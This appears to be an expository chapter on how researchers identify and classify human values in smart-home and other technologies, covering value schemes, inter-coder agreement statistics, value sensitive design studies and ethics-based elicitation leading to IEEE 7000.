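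Two schemes deal specifically with connected devices. In *Mapping the values of IoT*, Nicolescu, Huth and colleagues reviewed academic, business and government literature on the "internet of things" (IoT), or networks of connected devices. They distinguish social, economic and technical values, deliberately including economic worth, unlike the other schemes here. They call the three viewpoints "neither clear-cut nor mutually exclusive", since most mature products draw on all of them. The thermostat's presence detection has a social side in what it reveals about residents, an economic side in the gas it saves and a technical side in how accurately it detects people.

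Nicolescu and colleagues also separate the parts of these systems that ordinary people can see, such as home sensors and wearables, from the processes that mainly businesses and governments can reach. Most of the computation and business activity happens in those less visible processes, so someone who classifies only the features listed on a device's box could miss it. The three categories are too broad for much of an inspector's work, since privacy, fairness and care for relatives would all count as social.

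*A 'VALUES' Framework for Designing Internet of Things Applications* (Russo, 2016) offers designers questions in six areas where an application might have an impact. Russo is concerned that new applications bring significant risks as well as new capabilities to individuals, organisations and society. Questions suit an early stage of design because a designer can ask what an application might do to people before it has any finished features to classify. They are less convenient for comparing finished products, because two inspectors can answer the same question in ways that are hard to combine.

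### Five features under two schemes

To make the differences easier to see, here are five hypothetical smart-home features coded first under Schwartz's ten values and then under the list from value sensitive design.

| Feature | Schwartz's ten | Value sensitive design list |
|---|---|---|
| Valves that turn off radiators in empty rooms | Universalism, for the sake of nature; power, for the money saved | Environmental sustainability; human welfare |
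| An app that shows everyone on the account the history of each room | Benevolence or power, depending on who looks; works against self-direction | Human welfare; works against privacy |
| Voice control for lights | Self-direction | Universal usability; autonomy |
| A lock that records who opened the door | Security | Accountability; may work against privacy |
| Lamps that change colour in time with music | Hedonism; stimulation | No clear category |

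Privacy is the most awkward value to classify. It is not one of Schwartz's ten broad values, but it is among the 58 more specific ones he grouped under them, where it belongs to self-direction. Perera, Hussain and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* that software engineers typically think of privacy as part of security. Self-direction and security are on opposite sides of the circle, so a coder who follows Schwartz would record the room history as bad for openness to change, while one who follows the engineers would record the same problem as bad for conservation.

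On the other hand, Schwartz's categories include power, and the value sensitive design list does not. When a jealous husband checks the app to see whether his wife has gone out, she loses privacy and he gains control over her. A coder using the second list would record her loss of privacy, and perhaps of autonomy, but would have no category for the control he gains. That could matter to an inspector who wants to know why people buy such products.

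Money is also hard to classify. Schwartz puts wealth under power, so the motive of a pensioner who buys smart valves to afford her gas bill falls in the same category as the jealous husband's. The nineteen-value version handles this better because it separates control of resources from dominance over people. The other list counts her savings under human welfare, which includes material welfare. This seems more accurate, although human welfare is so broad that it could cover most of what anyone wants from a house.

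The coloured lamps exist for fun, which is not among the thirteen values on the value sensitive design list. An inspector who used this list for a whole shop of smart-home products might report that the entertainment systems embodied hardly any values, only because the list had no category for the ones they had. Schwartz's ten values would avoid this problem, but she would then have to classify as "security" both a lock that keeps burglars out and a record that lets the owner find out which guest left the door open.

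### Fixed lists and categories built from the data

An inspector can build categories from her own material instead of choosing an existing list. She notes what each feature seems to be for, in words close to those of the manual or the users. She then groups similar notes, defines each group and recodes all the material using those definitions. "Reassurance about relatives" might emerge as a single category, whereas under a fixed list it would be split between benevolence and security.

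Building categories is attractive when a technology raises problems that older lists did not anticipate. Vermanen, Rantanen and Harkke applied a well-known list of four ethical issues (privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility) to connected devices in small and medium-sized firms, from the point of view of individual employees. The list worked as a general tool but did not cover several issues specific to connected devices, so they proposed additional categories.

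A fixed list of values lets researchers compare studies, whereas two teams who each build their own categories may be unable to combine their results. It also helps them notice which values are missing. If no thermostat manual had anything to do with tradition, researchers who built their categories from those manuals would have no category for tradition and wouldn't notice its absence. Another reason to use Schwartz's existing scheme, according to Perera and colleagues, is that researchers who design their own categories may build in their own biases.

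Perera and colleagues considered whether software engineering needs its own version of Schwartz's scheme. Many papers in the field discuss sustainability, for example, which the scheme covers only as "protecting the environment" or "unity with nature". Perera and colleagues still urge extreme care in adapting the scheme, because researchers have spent decades validating it in some twenty cultures. This caution seems overstated for classifying papers or products. The validation showed that the categories fit people's priorities, which is little reason to keep them intact for other purposes.

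In their work on software with not-for-profit organisations, Whittle and colleagues used Schwartz's values to start a discussion and let participants replace his terms with their own. The team then wrote a "values portrait", which describes what a value means in one project. In one case "reputation" became "will not embarrass me", which a designer can more easily turn into a requirement. The drawback is that people on another project may mean something quite different by "reputation".

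Sometimes the method determines whether categories are set in advance or built from the data. Software that finds values in text by looking up words in a dictionary needs its categories in advance, while researchers who study chatbots have built categories from very large numbers of conversations. Where there is a choice, it seems sensible to start with a fixed list, put whatever doesn't fit into a separate category, and build new categories from what collects there. This would accommodate the coloured lamps, but it would help less with privacy, because a coder who can force privacy into self-direction has no reason to set it aside.

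### How far two coders agree

Researchers have at least two people separately sort the same features into the same set of categories, then measure how much they agree. If their results differ, either the rules are unclear or the cases are hard.

Suppose two coders each decide, for 100 smart-home features, whether the feature serves security.

| | Second coder: security | Second coder: not security | Total |
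|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: security | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: not security | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 features, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Some of this agreement would be due to chance, because even if both coders had applied the label at random to 30% of the features, they would still have agreed fairly often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

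By chance, both would say "security" with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and both would say "not security" with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.58. Kappa is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = \frac{0.22}{0.42} \approx 0.52$$

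Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. By a common convention, 0.52 counts as moderate agreement.

Kappa can be low for rare values even when coders seldom disagree. Suppose both coders mark 5 features as serving courtesy, each marks another 5 alone, and neither marks the remaining 85. They agree on 90 features out of 100, but chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, so kappa is only about 0.44. Most of their agreement is on features that neither coder links to courtesy, which is easy to reach when a value is rare. A study that reports only the percentage of agreement can therefore make its coding of rare values look more reliable than it is.

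A high kappa shows that coders apply a category consistently, but they can do so even when the category is wrong. If one team's rules put privacy under self-direction and another's put it under security, the coders within each team could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, while the two teams classified every privacy feature differently. A high kappa also does not show that the features protect privacy, because two coders can believe the same false advertisement.

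### Values in software engineering papers

Perera and colleagues faced these problems on a large scale when they studied how much attention software engineering researchers pay to human values. They classified 1,350 papers, published between 2015 and 2018 in two leading conferences and two leading journals, by Schwartz's ten categories and 58 specific values. Two of seven raters were randomly assigned to each paper, and they read only its title, abstract and keywords.

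In a pilot with 49 papers, raters found that they could connect almost any paper to a value. Every paper could count under "wisdom" because all research adds to knowledge, and a paper on software testing could count under "helpful" because it helped testers. For the main study, the team counted a paper only if it was "directly relevant", meaning that its main aim was to define, measure or otherwise address a particular value. Raters could choose up to three values per paper. To suit the data, the team also extended its fixed list with a category called "Holistic View" for papers about values in general.

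When two raters disagreed, they discussed the paper, and if they still disagreed, a third rater joined them. The team then calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that, unlike Cohen's kappa, can handle more than two raters. It was 0.92 for whether a paper was directly relevant, 0.87 for the category and 0.79 for the specific value. These figures are high partly because the team calculated them after the discussions, so they show that the raters could usually reach a consensus. Anyone reusing the categories would also want to know how often the raters agreed before they talked, which was probably less often.

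The raters judged 216 papers, or 16%, directly relevant to human values and 1,105 not directly relevant. They could not agree about the other 29. They found no papers for 35 of the 58 values, and the categories of tradition, stimulation and hedonism were empty. The most common specific value was "helpful", with 38 papers, followed by privacy and protecting the environment. Perera and colleagues conclude that human values receive only limited attention in the leading publications, though they accept that such work may appear elsewhere and that many technical papers do not need to address values. The 16% depends on the strict definition of relevance, since nearly every paper would have counted under the pilot's looser rule.

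Security was the largest category, with 80 papers, but this may not mean security in Schwartz's sense. Perera and colleagues attribute the result to security being a well-recognised quality of software. Protecting a program against attackers is narrower than the safety and stability of society, and Whittle and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, list security as a technical value rather than a human one. The raters were also free to depart from Schwartz's grouping. In one journal, every relevant paper had privacy as its specific value and security as its category, so the raters evidently put at least some privacy papers under security, where engineers would expect them, rather than under self-direction, where Schwartz puts privacy.

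Perera and colleagues give the example of a paper on redesigning mobile apps to use less energy, which the raters coded as "protecting the environment". But the reason its abstract gives for the work is the limited battery power of mobile devices. Longer battery life doesn't obviously fit any of Schwartz's ten categories, and saving energy does help the environment, so two careful raters could easily agree on that label without capturing what the researchers were trying to achieve.

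## Asking stakeholders through value sensitive design

A set of categories helps an inspector sort values, but she still has to find out which values are at stake in a particular device. She can start by asking the people it affects, and value sensitive design offers procedures for doing so. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist, began developing the method in the 1990s and joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington in 1999. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) lists projects on browser privacy, implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice, which deals with the aftermath of wars and atrocities.

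The method is meant for designers who want to influence a product from the start, but much of it also works on a finished one. Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* advises that a project can begin with a value, a technology or a context of use.

### Three kinds of investigation

A conceptual investigation is mostly desk work. The researchers ask which people and values the technology affects, and they define those values precisely enough to recognise success or failure. An empirical investigation studies people through interviews, surveys, observation or measurements such as heart rate. It should show how people understand the values, which ones they consider most important and whether they act as they say. A technical investigation studies the technology itself. For example, a video link between offices can blur the picture to protect privacy, or keep it sharp so that colleagues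 can see who is in. Researchers can also use a technical investigation to build something new that serves a value they have already identified.

An early project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how researchers can use each of these investigations to correct the others. Friedman and colleagues describe how the team first drew on the rules for research on human subjects to define informed consent as requiring disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. The team used these five criteria to judge how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. By 1999, users could see more about cookies and had more ways to refuse them. But the browsers still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain what harm or benefit a cookie might bring.

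The team next redesigned the Mozilla browser. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and users could click on an entry to manage it. Trials during this work led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who face constant requests for consent may stop paying attention, or accept and refuse by rote, so a browser that prompted users about everything could nominally meet the original five criteria without obtaining real consent.

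Stakeholders' wishes can also require technical changes. Some users of UrbanSim, the city simulation mentioned earlier, cared about walkable neighbourhoods, and the software needed a finer spatial scale to model walking than to model driving. People sometimes value things that are not valuable, such as discrimination, so conceptual work may have to correct the interview findings. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) argues that designers should examine stakeholders' values critically, perhaps by deliberating with them, and stay open to values nobody mentioned.

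### Finding the stakeholders

For a stakeholder analysis of a thermostat, an inspector could list the direct stakeholders, then follow the device from installation to removal to find the indirect ones. These would include the visiting nurse, the installer, a lodger and the next tenant, who may inherit the old settings. For each role, she would write down what the person could gain or lose and which values are involved. She would interview people from the most affected groups and add anyone they mentioned whom she had missed.

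Jois and Landau reviewed the literature in 2026 for *Improving Adoption of Home IoT Beyond Single-Family Homes* and found that almost all studies of what smart home users want covered single-family houses. In rented flats, dormitories and retirement communities, the person who owns a device often isn't the person who lives with it. Jois and Landau therefore divide stakeholders into occupants, owners and managers, developers, and authorities such as local regulators. They adapted this scheme from research on how people and buildings affect each other, and separated owners and managers from occupants because their incentives differ.

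For example, a landlord may want a thermostat that keeps an empty flat warm enough to stop the pipes freezing and limits how high the tenant can set it. A log of everything a smart fridge does helps a repairer find a fault, but also exposes the tenant's daily routine. Jois and Landau think a landlord could reasonably learn how much water a tenant uses, but not pass the figure to the tenant's next landlord. A builder may have chosen the whole system before there was any tenant to ask.

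Including these people makes the analysis more complete, but most of them have more power than the tenants. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginalised people or future generations. An inspector who interviews a landlord and a tenant once each does not make them equally powerful. Jois and Landau interviewed nobody themselves, so their review is better evidence of whom to ask than of what landlords and builders would answer.

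### Techniques for drawing out values

Asking people whether they value privacy is not very informative, because most will say yes. Elicitation techniques give them something more definite to respond to.

A value scenario is a short story about life with the technology after it has become common and people have used it for years. The writer pays attention to indirect stakeholders and long-term effects. A scenario for the thermostat might describe a letting agent who looks through room histories before deciding whose lease to renew. The researcher then asks tenants, agents and owners what pleases or troubles them in the story, and why. A vivid story can give people a worry they didn't have before, so it would be sensible to write a second one in which the same feature does some good.

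In a value-oriented interview, the researcher describes a specific feature and asks whether it is all right or not all right. She asks for reasons, follows up on anything new the person raises, and then changes one detail at a time. For example, if a tenant accepts that her sister can see the room history, the researcher might ask whether she would still accept it if her landlord could see it too, or if the app kept it for a year. The researcher often learns more about the tenant's values from seeing which change alters her answer than from the first answer.

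Value dams and flows help researchers decide what to do when stakeholders disagree. A team that included Friedman introduced the technique in 2007, in work on a corporation's groupware (software for working together). A dam is a feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, and the designers remove it. A flow is a feature that many stakeholders like, and the designers give it priority over the remaining features. For example, if 40 people are going to rate three features of a thermostat, the designers might decide in advance that four strong objections make a feature a dam and 20 favourable answers make it a flow.

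| Feature | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off radiators in empty rooms | 1 | 29 | Flow |
| Shows room history to the whole account | 9 | 22 | Dam |
| Sends a monthly energy report | 0 | 12 | Neither |

A majority vote would have kept the shared history. The technique excludes it because strong objections count for more than mild approval. This protects minorities but also lets a small group block a useful feature. The answers don't determine where the thresholds should be. If only two of the 40 people were visiting nurses, both could object strongly to a feature without creating a dam, so it seems better to count each group of stakeholders separately.

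### A camera above a public plaza

In the early 2000s Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues wanted to know whether a screen could replace an office window. They put a high-definition camera on top of a university building, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and showed the live picture on a 50-inch screen that covered the window of an office below. Friedman and colleagues report preliminary results in which people looked at the screen as often as at a real window, but long looks through the real window relieved more stress.

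While planning this experiment, the team realised that people crossing the plaza were stakeholders too, because they would appear on the screen without knowing it. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 120 people, some on the plaza and some in the office.

Researchers surveyed people on the plaza. They explained in a questionnaire that someone's office was showing the plaza live and that faces were recognisable, and they asked for reactions before mentioning privacy. About half were surprised, and 22% said that the display violated their privacy. Of those, 36% thought it would still do so if a big sign announced the camera.

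The questionnaire then listed seven places where the picture might appear, from an office in the same building to millions of homes around the world. This time 55% objected to at least one place, and 16% objected to all seven. Quoting a single figure for "concern about privacy" could mislead, because the 22% describes reactions to the installation as it was, while the 55% includes reactions to what it might become.

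Distance mattered more than the size of the audience. Only 24% objected to an office with a window in the same building, but 47% objected to an apartment half a mile away. Among the 294 people whose answers varied from place to place, 80% objected to that single apartment, while 66% objected to thousands of homes in the same city. The interviews suggested that this was because someone among many viewers might see an accident and help, whereas one person who chooses to watch a plaza from home may have a bad motive. A designer who assumed that fewer viewers always meant more privacy would have misjudged these objections.

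To compare the people on the screen with the people who watched it, the team interviewed 30 people on the plaza and 30 in the office with the screen. Another 60 sat in the same office and only imagined the screen, half with a view through the real window and half with a curtain drawn across it. Each group had equal numbers of men and women. The table gives the percentage who said that showing the picture in a particular place was "not all right".

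| Where the picture appears | Men watching | Men on plaza | Women watching | Women on plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| Apartment half a mile away | 0 | 21 | 53 | 47 |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 7 | 27 | 40 | 57 |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 40 | 47 | 50 |

If the team had interviewed only men at the screen, they would have found almost no objection to the camera. Men on the plaza objected significantly more often across the seven places. Women objected about equally often in both positions, so the female office occupants largely raised the concerns that the male occupants did not. Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for instance to stalking, and have that concern in more of their roles. The comparison fits this explanation but does not test it. With about 15 people in each column, one person's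 answer also changes a figure by about seven percentage points.

Men who imagined the screen were also more critical than men who had it in front of them. Of those who imagined it, 40% in the room with the window and 47% in the room with the curtain objected to the apartment half a mile away, compared with none of the men with the real screen. This complicates eliciting values before a device exists. People may judge an imaginary device more severely than a real one that benefits them, or the benefit may make them less attentive to other people's interests.

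The interviewers also asked for reasons. The team developed ten categories of reasons from half of the transcripts, drawing partly on philosophical ideas, and then applied them to all the transcripts. A second coder checked 24 interviews, and the two coders' agreement on the reasons had a kappa of 0.82. When people approved of the display, they mostly said that they enjoyed or didn't mind it, that it was like an ordinary window or webcam, or that one expects to be seen in public. When they disapproved, they appealed to informed consent in 38% of cases on average, to privacy in 29% and to welfare in 25%. Some found the display less fair than an ordinary window, through which people on the plaza can look back. Asking only about privacy would have missed many of these reasons.

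Friedman and colleagues accept that their questions directed attention to privacy and that the results may be an upper bound on concern. But they kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment and opening questions, and many participants said that their privacy was intact. The sample is another limitation, since 90% of the interviewees were between 18 and 25 and all were on one American campus. The University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006) mentions a follow-up study in Stockholm that found a similar pattern.

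### Energy management in 28 families

In *User values of smart home energy management system*, Tuomela, Iivari and Svento (2019) interviewed members of 28 families about systems that connect a home to the electricity grid and move consumption to off-peak hours. They included experienced, new and potential users to learn about both expectations and experience.

The researchers used sensory ethnography, which looks at how people experience a place through their senses. Someone who says she wants "comfort" may mean warm bathroom tiles, a quiet bedroom or light in the kitchen on a winter morning, and an interviewer can find out which by asking about these sensations. A companion paper, *Warmth is more than temperature, it is a feeling* (Tuomela, Iivari and Svento, 2020), describes the sensory experience of home as something people share and negotiate. Different parts of the home have different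 requirements. People would not compromise on comfort at the heart of the home, but there were still opportunities to manage energy.

The families connected the systems with saving money, environmental sustainability, comfort and security. Some users also valued stimulation, creativity and autonomy, which could conflict with other family members' values and with those already built into the systems. For example, a teenager might like to experiment with the settings while a father wants the temperature left alone. A questionnaire addressed to whoever pays the bill would probably miss such a conflict. The study covered 28 families, so it is good evidence that these values and conflicts occur, but it can't show how common they are.

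### Whose values the researchers find

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued in *Values as lived experience* (2009) that starting from a list of values can lead researchers to overlook the values people actually have. They wanted researchers to discover values in people's lives before classifying them. The energy study gives their argument some support, because stimulation and creativity are missing from the thirteen values that Friedman and colleagues listed for designers. The plaza study is more mixed, because the team chose privacy as the topic but asked open questions that let people bring in consent, fairness and much else.

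Borning himself joined the critics in *Next steps for value sensitive design* (2012), where he and Michael Muller objected that publications on the method gave too little space to participants' voices and did not make clear where the researchers were speaking for themselves. Such a report may present the researchers' interpretation as the stakeholders' own view. *The Watcher and the Watched* quotes its interviewees at some length, but the team still decided how to group and label their remarks. Friedman and colleagues defended this kind of coding by arguing that narrative accounts of individuals, though richer, are less suited to finding patterns among 120 people.

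In their 2019 book on value sensitive design, Friedman and David Hendry describe seventeen methods, several of which address these complaints. Value source analysis separates the designers' personal values from those that the project supports and those that stakeholders hold. In ethnographically informed inquiry, researchers typically spend longer with people in their own surroundings. The action-reflection model, from 2013, lets stakeholders as well as designers write the prompts for a design session. Friedman and Hendry also narrowed the earlier definition of a value, what people find important in life, by adding "a focus on ethics and morality". They committed value sensitive design to human well-being, justice and dignity, partly in response to criticism that it lacked an ethical theory.

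These methods make it easier to see who holds which values, and they give stakeholders more influence over the questions. Researchers still influence the results, because they choose whom to invite and decide when two people mean the same thing by "comfort". Publishing the questions and coding rules, as the plaza team did, would help others see where those choices affected the results.

### What people care about and what a system does

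Even a perfect interview would show only what people care about in a system, which may differ from what the system embodies. In a later experiment, *Impacts of home energy management systems on electricity consumption*, Tuomela, de Castro Tomé and colleagues compared changes in electricity use with the values they had drawn from interviews in each household. The system cut consumption in the winter months by up to 30%, though the amount varied greatly between households and from month to month. Consumption fell even in homes that valued comfort over savings or sustainability. An inspector who had only interviewed those households might not have guessed that their system served sustainability.

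It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and rule out a disvalue because few stakeholders object. Most people on the plaza did not think the display violated their privacy, but it showed recognisable faces to a stranger whom they could not see. Counting their opinions cannot establish whether the installation embodied a disvalue.

Van de Poel would settle such questions by testing a prototype in proper use, as his account of embodied value requires, and also in unexpected uses. For example, if a tenant worries that her landlord can read the thermostat's room history, the inspector can check by logging in with a landlord's account.

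## Finding values with the help of ethical theories

Manders-Huits (2010) objects in *What Values in Design?* that value sensitive design lacks a method for separating genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". For example, an inspector may learn from interviews that most tenants want privacy and that one of them wants his bedroom at exactly 21 degrees, but she still has to decide which of these wishes are moral matters.

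In her thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*, which includes the article as a chapter, Manders-Huits imagines a website that advises patients with aneurysms on their treatment. The patients cannot see how the software arrives at its advice or what the alternatives are. If many of them told researchers that it threatened their autonomy, some might have misunderstood the software, and two who both said "autonomy" might mean different things. Even if they all understood it and agreed, the researchers would have learned only what patients think. Designers who decided what they ought to build on that basis alone would be deriving an "ought" from an "is", which she calls the naturalistic fallacy.

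This last charge is fair only against designers who go straight from a survey to a design and skip the method's conceptual work. But Manders-Huits argues that the method's definitions of values are too undeveloped to correct what stakeholders say, and that it offers no principle for deciding between values such as autonomy and trust when they conflict. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* suggests that moral values are the ones that override others, so a walk in the woods may be a value without being a moral one. This definition is reasonable, but applying it requires already knowing which values should take priority over others.

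Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, accept much of the objection and propose that designers choose an ethical theory, announce it at the start of a project and keep to it. The theory would give designers arguments for putting one value before another, and outsiders would know which moral assumptions lay behind the results. They leave the choice of theory to the designers, but doubt that the most famous theories can be applied directly, because a principle such as "produce the most happiness" is too abstract for designers to work out what to build.

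Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer "mid-level" theories, which are sets of principles for a particular field, such as medical ethics. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about the foundations of morality can both accept that medical researchers must respect their subjects' autonomy, and can then work out what this requires in a given case. Another candidate is the capability approach, which considers what people are really able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* applies it to medical products. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people may weigh the same principles differently, so stating a commitment to a theory makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't necessarily resolve them.

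### Three questions for a product team

Ethical theories may be useful for raising questions even when they are too abstract to settle them. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2022) turns three famous theories into questions that a product team can answer.

| Theory | Question for the team | What the team writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good they do overall | If the product came into wide use, what could happen to its users and to others it affects? | Benefits and harms, and the value each one concerns |
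| Virtue ethics, which is about good character | What virtues or vices could people develop as a result of its wide use? | Effects on character, and the virtue each one concerns |
| Duty ethics, or deontology, which is about what people must do whatever the outcome | Which of your own maxims, among those you would want as universal laws, would it support or undermine? | Maxims, and the value behind each one |

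A maxim is a personal rule of conduct, such as "I do not read other people's letters." Kant held that we should act only on maxims that we could will to be universal laws.

The team answers the questions in the order they appear in the table. In pilot studies, people had the most ideas about consequences and were most critical when they thought about duties, so the team can use the last question to reconsider its earlier answers.

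Manders-Huits's objection still partly applies to the question about duties, because the question relies on maxims that team members already hold. Someone who has never examined her maxims can simply write down a favourite opinion. Bednar and Spiekermann recognise this danger, citing Adolf Eichmann's claim at his trial that he had lived by Kant's principles. They worry that a business team might similarly mistake growth or profit for a moral law.

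### A study of three products

In 2017 and 2018, 71 master's students of information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business tried out the questions. Twelve analysed a fictitious app that assigns food deliveries to bicycle couriers, and 24 analysed a fictitious smart teddy bear. The other 35, nearly all in pairs, analysed a real start-up's telemedicine platform, where patients talk to a general practitioner by video and get referrals to specialists whom other doctors recommend.

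All the students first drew up an ordinary technology roadmap. They listed the characteristics the product should have over the next five years, the technical capabilities these would require, and anything they could learn from competitors. They then had about six hours of lectures on the three theories before answering the questions.

Bednar (2023), in *Bridging ethics and technology design*, compares students' roadmaps with their ethical analyses. The roadmaps contained an average of 5.4 ideas about values per student or pair, and the ethical questions produced 17.8 new ones. The roadmaps mentioned no harmful effects, while the ethical analyses mentioned about ten each.

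The instructions probably account for part of this difference. The roadmap exercise did not ask for harms, and the students had spent hours on the product before they reached the ethical questions. Bednar left out ideas that a student merely repeated, but she advises caution because everyone did the tasks in the same order. A better comparison would include a group that listed harms and benefits without lectures on moral philosophy, since practitioners of value sensitive design already make such lists.

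Two coders sorted the answers to the three questions for the teddy bear and the courier app into instrumental values, which are means to something else (such as ease of use), intrinsic values, which are good in themselves (such as health), and virtues. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for the teddy bear and 0.65 for the courier app. The table combines the results for all three products.

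| | Consequences | Character | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 583 | 386 | 295 |
| Different values and virtues | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| Share of ideas about instrumental values | 47% | 13% | 22% |
| Share about intrinsic values | 47% | 21% | 57% |
| Share about virtues | 6% | 66% | 21% |

The question about consequences produced the most ideas, but not a wider range of values. Many of those ideas concerned health, privacy and profit, which at least a third of the students named for every product. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that the students mentioned such values because they are prominent in public debate.

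People named 44 of the study's 47 virtues when asked about character. This is hardly surprising, since the question was about virtues, but they had rarely thought of virtues when listing consequences, even though a change in someone's character is also a consequence.

The result for duties depends partly on the coding. The coders asked what each value was good for, and counted it as intrinsic if there was no answer. They classed privacy as intrinsic, but privacy is good for things such as keeping strangers from learning a child's routine. More than half of the participants named privacy in answer to the question about duties, so classing it as instrumental would reduce the 57%.

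### The smart teddy bear

The students who analysed the teddy bear imagined that they had just become product managers at the toy maker Fisher-Price, which was launching a bear that could talk to children aged two to nine. When they considered the consequences, 20 of the 24 students mentioned knowledge or education, 13 mentioned privacy, 11 mentioned the relationship between child and parents, and eight mentioned friendship between the child and the machine.

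When considering character, 13 students mentioned kindness, which a child might learn from the bear's polite speech. Eleven mentioned courage, which a child might lose if she always had a digital companion with her. Interviews could easily miss this possible loss, because a four-year-old cannot say whether a toy will make her less brave in a few years, and her parents may be too pleased with the toy to consider the question.

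When they considered duties, 15 students mentioned privacy and 14 mentioned knowledge, largely repeating their earlier answers. But five also mentioned freedom, which fewer than five had named for either of the other questions.

These figures count benefits and harms together. For example, "knowledge" covers both the prediction that the bear will teach a child about animals and the prediction that it will teach her nonsense. An inspector would need to read the descriptions before using the counts, and even then she would have only predictions about a toy that nobody had built.

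Bednar and Spiekermann compared the students' answers with eleven themes that other researchers had found in 84 documents on AI ethics. For the teddy bear, the students covered every theme except transparency, a strange omission for a talking toy, since parents would want to know what it records and who receives the recordings. With a fixed list, they would have remembered it, so it seems sensible for a team to check its answers against such a list after finishing.

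Thinking of harms did not make the students much more cautious about the product. After the roadmap and again after each ethical analysis, they said whether they would invest in it. Bednar reports that they remained optimistic overall and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down. She interprets this as a bias in favour of new technology.

Students may have had other reasons to invest. Those who analysed the bear or the courier app proposed improvements before they decided, so a student who chose to invest may have had a safer bear in mind. Bednar saw this problem and asked the telemedicine group to decide both before and after proposing improvements. Students analysing the teddy bear also had instructions to play the role of someone who wanted to make the product succeed for Fisher-Price and work there for at least another five years, and rejecting the bear would have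 meant stepping out of that role.

### Students and Western theories

The participants were in their mid-twenties on average and had training in both business and computing. Many probably also had jobs, since 74% of master's students at Austrian public universities work at least 20 hours a week. They could plausibly stand in for junior product managers, but Bednar and Spiekermann do not know how experienced professionals, engineers or ethicists would answer. Bednar suggests that profit came up so often because these were business students. No one took part as a parent, although parents would probably know more about how a child treats a favourite toy.

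The answers were also mostly about individuals. For each of the three questions, about half of the ideas concerned only an individual's well-being or character. Only about a tenth of all ideas concerned society, and less than 2% of the answers to any question concerned the natural environment. Bednar and Spiekermann mention only one environmental benefit when they discuss this gap, a greener city with couriers on bicycles instead of in cars. Their table shows that a quarter of the students who analysed the teddy bear also named environmental protection, so students neglected the environment slightly less than the discussion suggests. The neglect is still striking, because a battery-powered toy will eventually become electronic waste.

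Bednar and Spiekermann point out that traditional Western theories are mainly about human beings, which may explain the gap. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, since the question about consequences asked what would happen to stakeholders, and few people think of a river as one. Or the students may have been more interested in people. Everyone used the same three theories, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

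It also cannot show whether the focus on individuals comes from Western philosophy. The students had many nationalities, but they were all studying in Vienna and had heard the same lectures. Bednar and Spiekermann recommend trying other traditions, such as Confucianism and Buddhism. For example, a question based on Confucian ethics might be how the bear would affect what parents and children owe each other. If similar students answered it with more ideas about families and society, that would be some evidence that the choice of theory matters.

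### From values to requirements

The three questions are also part of an engineering standard, which IEEE issued in 2021 as IEEE 7000. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it the next year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The standard grew out of Spiekermann's earlier work on designing systems around values, so the student study is not an independent test of the approach. A practical version of the standard, called value-based engineering, has three stages.

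A team first describes the planned system, its setting and its stakeholders. It also checks how much control it will have over outside partners, because a toy maker that sends children's speech to another company's servers cannot promise privacy on its own.

The team then explores values by answering the three questions and adding a perspective from the culture where people will use the system. It groups the answers by value and ranks the groups. A team working on the teddy bear might put "strangers could listen in" and "the company keeps recordings" under privacy, and "she tells the bear instead of her father" under the relationship between child and parents. It might then rank privacy first.

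In the last stage, the team turns the highest-ranked values into "ethical value requirements", which can be technical or organisational. For the teddy bear, one such requirement might be that nobody outside the family can hear what the child says. The team then considers what could violate this requirement, using a threat analysis for a low-risk system or a fuller impact assessment for a high-risk one. It uses the results to derive specific system requirements, such as processing speech inside the bear and fitting a switch that cuts power to the microphone. An organisational requirement might forbid staff to listen to recordings.

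Engineers can trace each system requirement back to the value behind it, which makes it harder to drop the switch later just to save money. But the ranking still depends on the team's judgement. If the team ranked entertainment above privacy, it could follow the same steps and build a bear that listened all day. Under value-based engineering, senior managers are therefore expected to endorse the chosen values, and companies are expected to publish them. Companies are also expected to consider abandoning a product whose ethical problems they cannot solve. The students' investment decisions suggest this may be one of the hardest expectations to meet, since a company has more to lose than a student by rejecting its own product.

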